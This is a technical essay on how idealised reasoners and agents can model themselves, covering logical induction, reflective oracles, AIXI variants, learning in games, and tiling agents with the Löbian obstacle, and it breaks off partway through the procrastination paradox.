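A coherent reasoner that accepts arithmetic is certain from the start of every number a given program will print. A reasoner without this *logical omniscience* has not yet worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can be unsure of such a number and improve its guess with experience. If a program produces the reasoner's own probabilities, the reasoner can learn about them the same way it learns about the outputs of other programs.

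Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two reasons why we may not know what a computer will output. We may not know its input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we did not see, and only an observation can tell us how the coin landed. Or we may know both the input and the program but have had no time to work out the result, which we can learn by thinking for longer.

Schwarz says in *Logical omniscience* that in the hard cases where people miss what follows from their beliefs, they lack access to information they already have. For example, a chess player who allows checkmate in two moves already knew how every piece could move. An explanation of the checkmate would tell her no new facts, because she had only failed to put together the ones she knew. A reasoner's beliefs about itself can fail in the same way. It may store 0.8 as its probability for H(1) and still give a low probability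 to the sentence "I give H(1) a probability of 0.8".

Christiano turned to limited reasoners in 2014, in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to MIRI's *New report*, he suggested a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them on observations, and he wanted to take this broader look before returning to reflection and truth. The main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues group his work with methods that let A be more probable than B until someone proves that A implies B. They object that this does not determine which probabilities to assign before the proof.

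### Prices and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of φ is 0.75 on day n, the reasoner must be willing to buy or sell shares in φ at $0.75 that day. Meanwhile, a *deductive process* lists theorems. For example, by day n it may have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

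A *trader* is a strategy that places orders each day, based on all prices up to and including that day's. It is *efficient* if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader doesn't need information about which sentences are true. If φ is cheaper than "not not φ", it can buy shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of "not not φ", whatever φ means.

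We value a trader's shares each day using that day's *plausible worlds*. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything the deductive process has listed so far. Many of these worlds are impossible, but the process has not yet listed the theorems that rule them out. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and plausible worlds, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

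A trader can profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but doesn't settle either φ or ψ on its own. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices never changed, the trader could exploit the market by repeating the purchase forever.

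The logical induction criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books. A bookie can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact the bookie knows, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. A logical inductor may lose money to a better-informed trader, but it must eventually stop the losses if the trader is efficient and risks only a limited sum.

### How one trader makes the prices settle

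Suppose that the price of φ never settled, and kept falling to $0.30 or less and rising to $0.70 or more. A trader could exploit this without ever holding more than one share. When the price is below $0.40, it buys some fraction of the amount it still has room for. This fraction rises steadily from nothing at $0.40 to the whole amount at $0.30. When the price is above $0.60, the trader sells a fraction of its holding, which rises from nothing at $0.60 to everything at $0.70. One swing of the price might go like this:

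| Day | Price | Order | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.35 | buy 0.5 | 0.5 | −$0.175 |
| 2 | $0.30 | buy 0.5 | 1 | −$0.325 |
| 3 | $0.50 | none | 1 | −$0.325 |
| 4 | $0.65 | sell 0.5 | 0.5 | $0 |
| 5 | $0.70 | sell 0.5 | 0 | $0.35 |

The trader earns at least $0.20 on every full swing and is never more than $0.40 down, even if φ is false. Endless swings would give it unlimited profits, so the price of every sentence in a logical inductor must converge. Similar traders force the limiting prices to be coherent and to give every theorem probability 1.

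A logical inductor also recognises patterns before the deductive process can confirm them. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although PA can prove this only for each particular input n, by running the program, and not in general. A trader could buy the claim about input n whenever its price on day n was below $0.99, wait for the program to finish, and repeat. The inductor must not allow the trader endless profits, so the price on day n of the claim about input n must tend to $1, even if the program needs far more than n days to finish.

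### How the algorithm finds its prices

A trader's orders depend on the day's prices, but the algorithm has to take those orders into account when it sets the prices. A trader that bought a share whenever its price was below 0.5 and sold one otherwise would trade at every price, so no choice of price would work. The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore place no order at some price in between.

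The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into a single large one, the pool, and finds prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain:

1. It lists the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that misses its limit places no order that day. The first n traders on the list take part on day n.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down the copy's orders where necessary, so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world.
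3. It adds up all the orders, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. All the copies together can then lose at most $2. If a single trader exploits the market, so does the pool, because a fixed fraction of unlimited winnings is still unlimited, and the other copies can cancel only $2 of it.
4. It searches through lists of fractions for prices at which the pool's orders on day n would gain at most $1/2ⁿ in any world.

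Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that the search succeeds. It applies to a rule that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, keeping the price between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain anything. Fractions close enough to these prices meet the condition in step 4. Over all days, the pool gains less than $1. It therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

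Christiano's theorem also relied on a fixed point, but it was in infinitely many dimensions and there was no method for finding it. Here, each day's orders involve only finitely many sentences, and an approximate fixed point is enough, so a program can find one by trial and error.

The algorithm has no special step for sentences about itself. The deductive process gives it only information such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", as Garrabrant and colleagues put it. If sentence 92305 is about the algorithm's own prices, the algorithm must learn to price it from such reports, as it does for sentences about prime numbers. In this respect, logical induction comes close to what Yudkowsky asked of naturalistic reflection.

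### Learning to read its own prices

For any particular sentence and day, a logical inductor may be wrong about its own price. The introspection theorem instead concerns sequences of sentences. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a sequence that a program can write down efficiently, and let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is between a and b". Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0 and are easy to compute. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

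- if the price of φₙ is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

The reason is that a trader can watch both prices and buy ψₙ whenever the price of φₙ is well inside the interval and ψₙ is still cheap. A program computes the prices, so the deductive process will eventually prove ψₙ by running that program for day n, and the share will pay $1. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for earlier shares to pay before it buys many more. Its profits will be unlimited unless the price of ψₙ rises towards 1 on such days. The trader thus uses one price to correct another in the same list, which is the kind of access that Schwarz's chess player lacked.

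The first half of the theorem resembles the outer reflection principle. The second half resembles its converse, which no coherent function can satisfy because of the sentence G, "You are not certain of this sentence". The theorem avoids this conflict because G violates the converse only at the endpoint of an interval, and the theorem does not cover prices within δₙ of an endpoint.

### The last digits of a liar's price

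For each day n, let Wₙ be a probabilistic liar, a sentence equivalent to "the price of Wₙ on day n is below 0.3". By the paradox-resistance theorem, the price of Wₙ on day n tends to 0.3 as n grows. If 0.3 is replaced by any other rational number strictly between 0 and 1, the price tends to that number instead.

If the price were below 0.29 on infinitely many of these days, Wₙ would be true on each of them, and a trader could keep paying less than $0.29 for shares worth $1. If the price were above 0.31 infinitely often, a trader could keep selling worthless shares for more than $0.31. The same argument works for any other margin around 0.3. But orders must vary continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 0.2999 and sells at 0.3001 neither buys nor sells at some price in between, and the price can settle near that point. Over time, traders that switch from buying to selling over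 ever narrower ranges force the price closer to 0.3.

The price on day n is an ordinary fraction, so it is either below 0.3 or not, and Wₙ is either true or false. But no efficient trader can keep predicting which. A trader that could foresee when the price would be just below 0.3 could buy Wₙ on those days for about $0.30 and collect $1 each time. The program fixes the last digits of the price, but no efficient method can reliably guess them, just as with distant digits of π. By any efficient test, the price appears 30% likely to be below 0.3. The proportion of true sentences among W₁, …, Wₙ also comes arbitrarily close to 0.3 infinitely often, although the theorem that implies this does not guarantee that it stays close.

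A trader with enough time could predict the digits by running the market's own program in advance. If an efficient program could calculate the price of Wₙ for day n, a trader could use it to decide whether to buy or sell one share. Either order is for a fixed number of shares, so it would not break the continuity rule, and the trader would gain at least $0.30 every time. A logical inductor therefore cannot be efficient by the standard it applies to its traders, and it must be slower than all of them to keep its own last digits unpredictable.

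In Christiano's theorem, the reasoner's doubt about the liar W concerns an infinitesimal difference between P('W') and 0.3. A logical inductor's doubt concerns an ordinary difference, such as whether a price is 0.29998 or 0.30001, and this difference shrinks as the days pass. The doubt about any one day is also temporary. Once the deductive process has calculated the price for day n, it can prove or disprove Wₙ, whose price then tends to 1 or 0. This later change doesn't cause a contradiction because Wₙ refers only to the price on day n. The dates partly replace Tarski's levels, but a sentence can still refer to its own price on the same day.

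### What it never learns about its limit

The introspection theorem applies to prices on particular days and does not extend to their limits. Take a logical inductor over PA, and let G* be a sentence equivalent to "the price of G* converges to a number below 1". In the limit, a logical inductor gives probability 1 only to theorems, because otherwise a trader could sell it shares of an unprovable sentence at prices ever closer to $1. If the limiting price of G* were 1, PA would therefore prove G*. Since PA proves only truths, G* would be true and its limiting price would be below 1, a contradiction. So the limiting price is below 1 and G* is true, but the reasoner never becomes certain of it. The outer reflection principle would require certainty about G*, so the limiting probabilities violate it.

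In return, the reasoner avoids the false certainties that the principle produced. The limit-computable function of Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat gives probability 0 to the consistency of its own theory if that theory is strong enough. A logical inductor over PA instead gives the consistency of PA a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. It also learns that PA is consistent up to any computable bound on proof length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" tends to 1.

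The reasoner never becomes certain of the general claim, because the deductive process never rules out nonstandard numbers that could code such a proof. But if we condition on the general claim, the conditional prices form a logical inductor over PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. This lets the reasoner adopt a statement that PA cannot prove. Taylor's plan was meant to make the reasoner certain that its own probabilities are accurate, and conditioning doesn't do that.

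### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor can also form expectations about its prices on a later day f(n), such as day 2n. Write Eₙ for its expectation on day n, which it calculates from the prices of claims such as "the quantity is above 0.1" and "the quantity is above 0.2", using finer steps each day. For any efficiently written sequence φ₁, φ₂, …, the difference between

Pₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n))

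tends to 0. This is an approximate form of van Fraassen's Reflection. The same holds for expectations about prices on day n itself, so a logical inductor also comes to satisfy Fallenstein's expectation principle for sentences more and more closely.

Suppose φ costs $0.40 today, but the market expects it to cost $0.60 on the later day. A trader can buy φ for $0.40 and sell a bundle of shares, priced at $0.60, that pays φ's price on the later day. When that day comes, the trader sells φ and uses the money to cover the bundle. It keeps $0.20, up to a small rounding error, whichever way the price has moved. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market.

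The drug LSQ was a counterexample to Reflection because it could make a person's future credences irrational. The theorem excludes such cases by definition, because the same program produces the later prices, and no efficient trader can exploit those either.

The self-trust theorem makes the expectation conditional. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, given that its later price for φ will be above p, is at least p, even if φ seems unlikely now. Taken literally, this would fail for a liar sentence Lₙ that is equivalent to "the price of Lₙ on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, Lₙ is false, so its probability given that price should be 0.

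The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above p" by a weight w, which is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in between otherwise. It says that

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

up to an error that tends to 0, where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For Lₙ, take p = 0.49 and δ = 0.005. Later prices just below and just above 0.5 now both have weight 1. The reasoner considers Lₙ about 50% likely across these cases, which is more than the required 49%. It will still answer "very low" if asked how likely Lₙ is, given that its later price is exactly 0.5. If asked the same question about a later price extremely close to 0.5, it will answer "roughly 0.5".

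### How long the learning takes

These theorems give no bound on how long the errors take to become small. Replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary numbers still leaves a logical inductor, so a user who sees the prices for the first million days cannot tell from the criterion alone whether the reasoner has learned anything about itself yet.

No program can calculate a general deadline either. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day after its deadline when the price was below 1 by more than that margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting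 price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would therefore decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it simulates ever more traders and searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They add that nobody can direct it to focus on one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. For the same reason, it cannot choose to devote extra computation to one of its own beliefs before acting on it.

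The self-knowledge in these theorems is about a program's mathematically defined output. If a computer fault changed a stored price, the theorems would still apply to the price the program should have produced. The reasoner would need outside evidence to notice the fault. The paper suggests reserving some sentences for webcam data, so that one inductor could learn about the physical world and logic at the same time, but it leaves this for future work.

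## Can an agent model a world that contains itself?

A logical inductor can learn what its own program will print. An agent that acts must also predict a world that includes its own computer and decisions. The best-known mathematical ideal of an agent is *AIXI*, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It builds on *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that weights every program that could be generating the data. A program's initial weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description, and the weights then shift towards the programs that predict the data well. AIXI uses a similar weighted mixture of programs to predict how its environment will respond to each action, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

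No program can compute the mixture's probabilities, but a program can produce estimates that rise towards them. The mixture's hypotheses are all the probability assignments that a program can approach in this way, so the mixture is one of its own hypotheses, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. AIXI is not one of them, because it has to know which of two actions has the higher value, and rising lower bounds on both values cannot establish this. AIXI's hypotheses therefore leave out every environment that contains an AIXI agent. If two such agents meet, nothing guarantees that their predictions of each other will become accurate. AIXI also has no hypothesis about itself, since its mixture predicts only what it will perceive, given its actions.

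In *Topological truth predicates* (2014), Benya Fallenstein argues that the difficulty is not specific to AIXI. An ideal Bayesian agent may be unsure which world it lives in, but for each possible world it is supposed to know everything that happens there, including its own actions. If a device could predict every machine, including machines that use the device, one could build a machine that uses it to predict its own action and then does the opposite. The usual way to avoid this contradiction is to restrict the device to predicting machines that use weaker devices or none. This is Tarski's hierarchy again, and it means that an agent can model only machines at levels below its own.

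In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) illustrate the problem with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If each simulates the other, both run forever. If each could predict the other correctly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the losing player would switch. Giving the players a halting oracle doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary programs but not programs that use a halting oracle.

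### Linking experience to the physical world

Even with unlimited power to predict, an agent would still have to work out which part of the world it is. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an essay on the site LessWrong, introduces this side of naturalized induction with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at a time. Each patch is cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y). So far Cai has seen

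CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and it has to predict the next four patches.

Cai assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a 3 × 3 grid. The tiles are white, black or grey and change according to fixed laws. The four patches in each group show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles look to Cai | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
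| Laws of the grid | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |
| Grid now | Bottom row and Cai black, upper right corner grey, the rest white | The same, but with the upper left corner grey too |
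| Next four patches | CYCM | CMCM |

The hypotheses differ over the cyan patch in the third group, which came from the north. Under A, the northern tile had turned black, while under B it was grey and only looked cyan. B has the simpler physics, but A has the simpler account of how the world produces Cai's experiences.

The essay calls such an account a *bridge hypothesis*. An agent needs one to test a theory about tiles against a stream of colours, and it has to weigh the complexity of the bridge against the complexity of the physics. If complicated bridges carry no penalty, the agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each linked to some elaborate experience. If the agent accepts only the simplest bridges, it will conclude that the physical world has the same structure as its sensations. Its designers cannot avoid the problem by fixing the bridge in advance,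 because they are not certain which physical theory is true or how the agent's perceptions arise from it.

An agent also needs a way to relate its computations to its own hardware. Cai represents itself as one black tile, but a single tile with three possible states cannot carry out Cai's computations. Either the computations take place outside the grid, or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks. An AI with a microscope might discover that it consists of transistors with positive and negative voltages, but it would still have to work out whether a positive voltage corresponds to a 1 or a 0 in its own data.

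### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano address the question of prediction and leave the bridges aside. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult. The programs may toss coins, so their outputs can be random. A question to the oracle consists of a program M, which may consult the same oracle, and a rational number p from 0 to 1. The oracle answers 1 or 0 according to two rules:

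- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

If M is certain to output 1 or 0, the second rule applies exactly when the probability of 1 is below p. Both rules hold however small the gap between that probability and p. If the two are equal, neither rule applies, and the oracle may answer at random with any bias. M may also run forever. If it outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.4 and 0 for p above 0.7, and may give either answer for values in between.

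Let X be the program that asks the oracle about X itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then X outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If q is below 1/2, X outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 1, which makes q equal to 1.
- If q is above 1/2, X outputs 1 with probability less than 1/2. The oracle must then always answer 0, which makes q equal to 0.
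- If q is 1/2, X outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Neither rule applies, so the oracle may toss a fair coin.

One half is therefore the only stable value. If X asks about the threshold 0.3 instead, it must output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7. Christiano's function P gives the same probabilities to the probabilistic liar W and its negation, respectively, but the oracle randomizes its answer and needs no infinitesimals.

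With the oracle's help, a program can find the output probability of any program that always halts, including itself, to within any margin. It first asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. If one of these thresholds equals the probability, the oracle's answer may be random, but the search still closes in on the right value. The program can never confirm that two probabilities are equal, though. The outer reflection principle similarly gives a reasoner arbitrarily precise, but not exact, knowledge of its own probabilities.

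### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof follows the pattern of Christiano's theorem. A candidate is a pair of infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. From any candidate, we form revised pairs as follows:

- If the old entry for M is above p, the revised oracle answers 1 to the question about M and p. If the entry is below p, it answers 0. If they are equal, any probability is allowed.
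- To revise the entry for M, we run M for one step. If M halts with output 1 or 0, that is the new entry. If M tosses a coin, it can continue in two ways, and we average the old entries for these two continuations using the coin's probabilities. If M consults the oracle, we average them using the old probabilities of the oracle's answers. After any other step, we copy the old entry for the rest of the computation.

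Any probability is acceptable when the entry equals p, so the allowed revisions form a convex set. The rest of Christiano's argument also applies here, and the same fixed-point theorem gives a pair of tables that is a revision of itself. In this pair, the entry for M is at least the probability that M outputs 1 and at most the probability that it doesn't output 0. These bounds are enough for the oracle to obey both rules.

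Fallenstein names Christiano's reflection principle and game theory as the two main inspirations for this work. Game theorists had long handled Matching Pennies by allowing *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, so their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*. The usual proof that every finite game has such an equilibrium relies on the same kind of fixed-point theorem. Fallenstein's own version used a function on pairs of sentences instead of an oracle. In a comment on it, Christiano recalled discussing an oracle with Scott Aaronson in March 2013, the month MIRI released his draft, and working out the details with Taylor that April.

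### From oracles to games

An agent can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Suppose that action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and that the agent values these outcomes at 1 and 0.75. Let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2,

which is 0.375 here. The agent asks the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and performs the action whose number it receives. Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the answer is 0 and the agent gets $20. If the two actions were equally good, the oracle could give either answer, and either would be fine.

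This agent asks the oracle one question and halts, without having to simulate its world, so another agent can include it in a model of the world without starting an endless loop. In Matching Pennies, if the oracle made the first player choose heads more than half the time, tails would be strictly better for the second player, who would always choose it. The first player would then always choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out every combination except both players choosing heads exactly half the time.

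Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle satisfies its conditions on the questions they ask. Each agent treats the other as an ordinary part of the world program, as it would a rock or a cloud, whereas in classical game theory the description of a game has to list its players.

A game may have several equilibria, and for each one, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. Which equilibrium they play therefore depends on the oracle, just as Christiano's principle left the probability of the truth-teller V open. These agents also defect in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein did not present this defection as desirable.

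### Learning how the others play

So far, the agents have had a description of each other's programs. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn each other's strategies in a game that repeats forever. They proved that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium if all the players act optimally given their beliefs and those beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player assigns positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

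This condition is hard to meet. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies has an optimal reply that is also in the set. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, optimal replies can fall outside the set. Adding the missing replies changes what the players believe about each other, which changes their optimal replies, and the new ones may also be missing from the set.

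Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, stop this regress by defining a class of all environments that a program can generate using one reflective oracle. Where a program might never produce its next output, the oracle's answers supply the missing probabilities. A weighted mixture of all these environments is also in the class. An optimal agent for the mixture can compare its actions by querying the oracle, as in the example with $20 and $15, so environments that contain such agents are in the class too. Each agent therefore has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also states, whereas AIXI does not.

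The agents must sometimes randomise. An optimal strategy that never randomises always exists, but it usually lies outside the class, because a program with the oracle cannot recognise ties between actions. This is also why an impossibility theorem by John Nachbar does not apply to the class. The theorem assumes that for every random strategy in a class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only picks actions the random strategy plays with more than some fixed probability. The assumption fails for a strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle what the t-th program on a list would do and does the opposite. If the t-th program is deterministic, its action in round t is one that this strategy never takes.

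The fixed-point proof does not identify a particular oracle, but Leike and colleagues show that one of them is limit-computable. Their program builds it from partial oracles. The k-th partial oracle answers only the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. The program runs the machines in these questions for k steps and checks whether any answer already breaks a rule. If none does, it adds another question and uses finer probabilities. If it finds no acceptable way to continue, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Since a reflective oracle exists, some sequence of partial oracles can be extended forever, and since each stage has only finitely many options, every answer eventually settles to any desired precision.

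It follows that reflective oracles cannot decide whether programs halt. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to decide halting, including the limit-computable one. A program that can decide halting can compute anything that is limit-computable, so it could compute that oracle's answer about itself without querying the oracle, then output the opposite. This output would not be random, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty, but its prediction would be wrong.

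Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result followed immediately. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, concede in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier work neither stated nor proved this quite correctly. They prove it for repeated games whose rules the players know.

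If the players don't know the rules, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to play well. Suppose that in Matching Pennies the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. Both could do better, but each may have started out nearly certain that any change of strategy would lead to zero reward forever. Such a player never experiments and so never discovers the mistake. Players can avoid this problem with *Thompson sampling*, in which they occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act for a while as if it were true. If every player does this in a computable game, the probability that a given player is within a given margin of the best response tends to 1.

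### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents in these results learn about each other, but they don't have to learn about themselves. Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt and colleagues described in 2023, must learn about itself. Instead of planning its whole future, it predicts its later actions from its earlier ones and picks the present action that is best given that prediction. Its predictions can become accurate only if its own strategy is among those it considers. Its designers assumed this without naming a class of strategies for which it is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. Proving that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI requires a further technical condition, which nobody has yet established for any class.

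Self-AIXI still has one model of itself and another of everything else. Meulemans and colleagues replace both with a single mixture over *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and perceptions. The agent's choice then becomes evidence about the other agents in its universe.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once and considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the same calculation gives 0.18. Let mutual cooperation be worth 2 points to each player and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperation is then worth 0.82 × 2 = 1.64 points on average, and defection is worth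 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates.

Fallenstein and colleagues have their agents consider only what an action causes. The other player's probability of cooperating would then be 0.5 whether the agent cooperates or defects, so defecting would earn an expected 2 points and cooperating only 1. Philosophers disagree about which calculation is rational. Meulemans and colleagues use conditional probabilities, partly because this makes new forms of cooperation possible and partly because current AI models also predict this way. They also prove that Solomonoff's weights always create some connection between an agent's strategy and its environment. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, so it starts with a higher weight.

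An agent of this kind must never be certain of what it will do. If it gave an action probability 0, it could not calculate what would follow from that action, because conditioning on an event with probability 0 is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability.

An agent can include its own actions in the sequence it predicts and still be missing from its own hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wyeth and Hutter about *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff induction to actions and perceptions together. No program can approximate joint AIXI's behaviour from below, so, like AIXI, it is missing from its own hypotheses. It also fails to learn certain uncomputable sequences. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent among its own hypotheses in two ways. The first extends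 the reflective oracle to universes. The second uses a *reflective universal inductor*, a predictor that covers universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

### What the oracle leaves out

Fallenstein and colleagues write the oracle into the laws of physics of their imaginary worlds. In a grid like Cai's, for example, the laws for changing the tiles could refer to the oracle's answers. The agent's program would then be an ordinary part of the world, but most of its reasoning would take place in a single call to the oracle, and no tiles would compute the answer. A bridge hypothesis about hardware would therefore have nothing to connect the agent's thoughts to. The agent would also have no reason to ask whether its predictions come from a processor that is slow, overheated or short of memory.

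Limit-computability only partly solves this problem. A physical computer could run the program that approximates a reflective oracle, but nobody could tell how far its current answers were from the final ones.

The agents also have to share one oracle. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Drivers who share an oracle pick the same side, but if they have separate oracles, one may be sure that everyone keeps left while the other is sure that everyone keeps right, even though each oracle obeys the rules. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for players in general. They consider the assumption sensible for an agent's models of itself and its environment, and they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

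The universes of Meulemans and colleagues do not identify the agent's hardware either. A program in the mixture may simulate a whole physical world, including the computer on which the agent runs, but nothing in the mixture identifies which simulated object is that computer. The agent judges the program only by how well it predicts the sequence of actions and perceptions.

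## Can an agent act on its self-knowledge and trust its successors?

An agent that knows which part of the world is its own computer can rewrite the program running there or build a second machine to continue its work. Demski and Garrabrant treat the two cases as one problem because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. In both cases, the agent has to judge a successor before it knows what the successor will do. Christiano's theorem came out of attempts to solve this problem.

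Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied it in a 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of agents very like themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Their agents act only on proof. The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, defends this choice on the grounds that small risks accumulate. If statistical tests leave each change with a 0.1% chance of disaster, an agent that makes 1,000 independent changes has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. A proof carries no such risk per step, provided its axioms are true.

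### Each generation weaker than the last

Suppose an agent runs a computer and has the goal Safe, which says that a certain file is never overwritten. The agent uses a theory T₁ and performs an action b only if T₁ proves b → Safe. It considers handing the computer over to a successor that follows the same rule with a theory T₂. T₁ then has to prove that the file will be safe in the successor's hands:

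1. If the successor performs b, then T₂ proves b → Safe. T₁ can establish this by examining the successor's program.
2. If T₂ proves b → Safe, then b → Safe.
3. So if the successor performs b, then Safe.

Line 2 is the statement that T₂ is sound about such claims, and the agent needs this statement for all possible actions at once. If T₂ were the same theory as T₁, then by Löb's theorem T₁ would prove b → Safe for every action b, including overwriting the file. An agent whose theory T₁ has true axioms therefore cannot approve a successor that uses T₁.

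An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. An agent with PA₁, here PA plus its uniform soundness schema, can build one that uses PA. But that successor cannot build another agent with PA, so it has to choose an even weaker theory. Starting with PA₂ only postpones the problem by one generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

The agent could avoid line 2 if it could foresee and check each of the successor's actions itself. That is unrealistic if the successor is more intelligent. Someone who could predict every move of a better chess player, for example, would already play as well as that player. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, consider the case of a more intelligent successor vital for the safety of self-improving AI.

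### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a consistent infinite chain of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory proves that the next is sound, so the chain never runs out of successors. However, agents that use it can put off an important task forever.

Suppose that the agents' goal is for somebody to press a button, no matter when. Agent n presses it unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will. Tₙ can then reason as follows:

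1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or does not.
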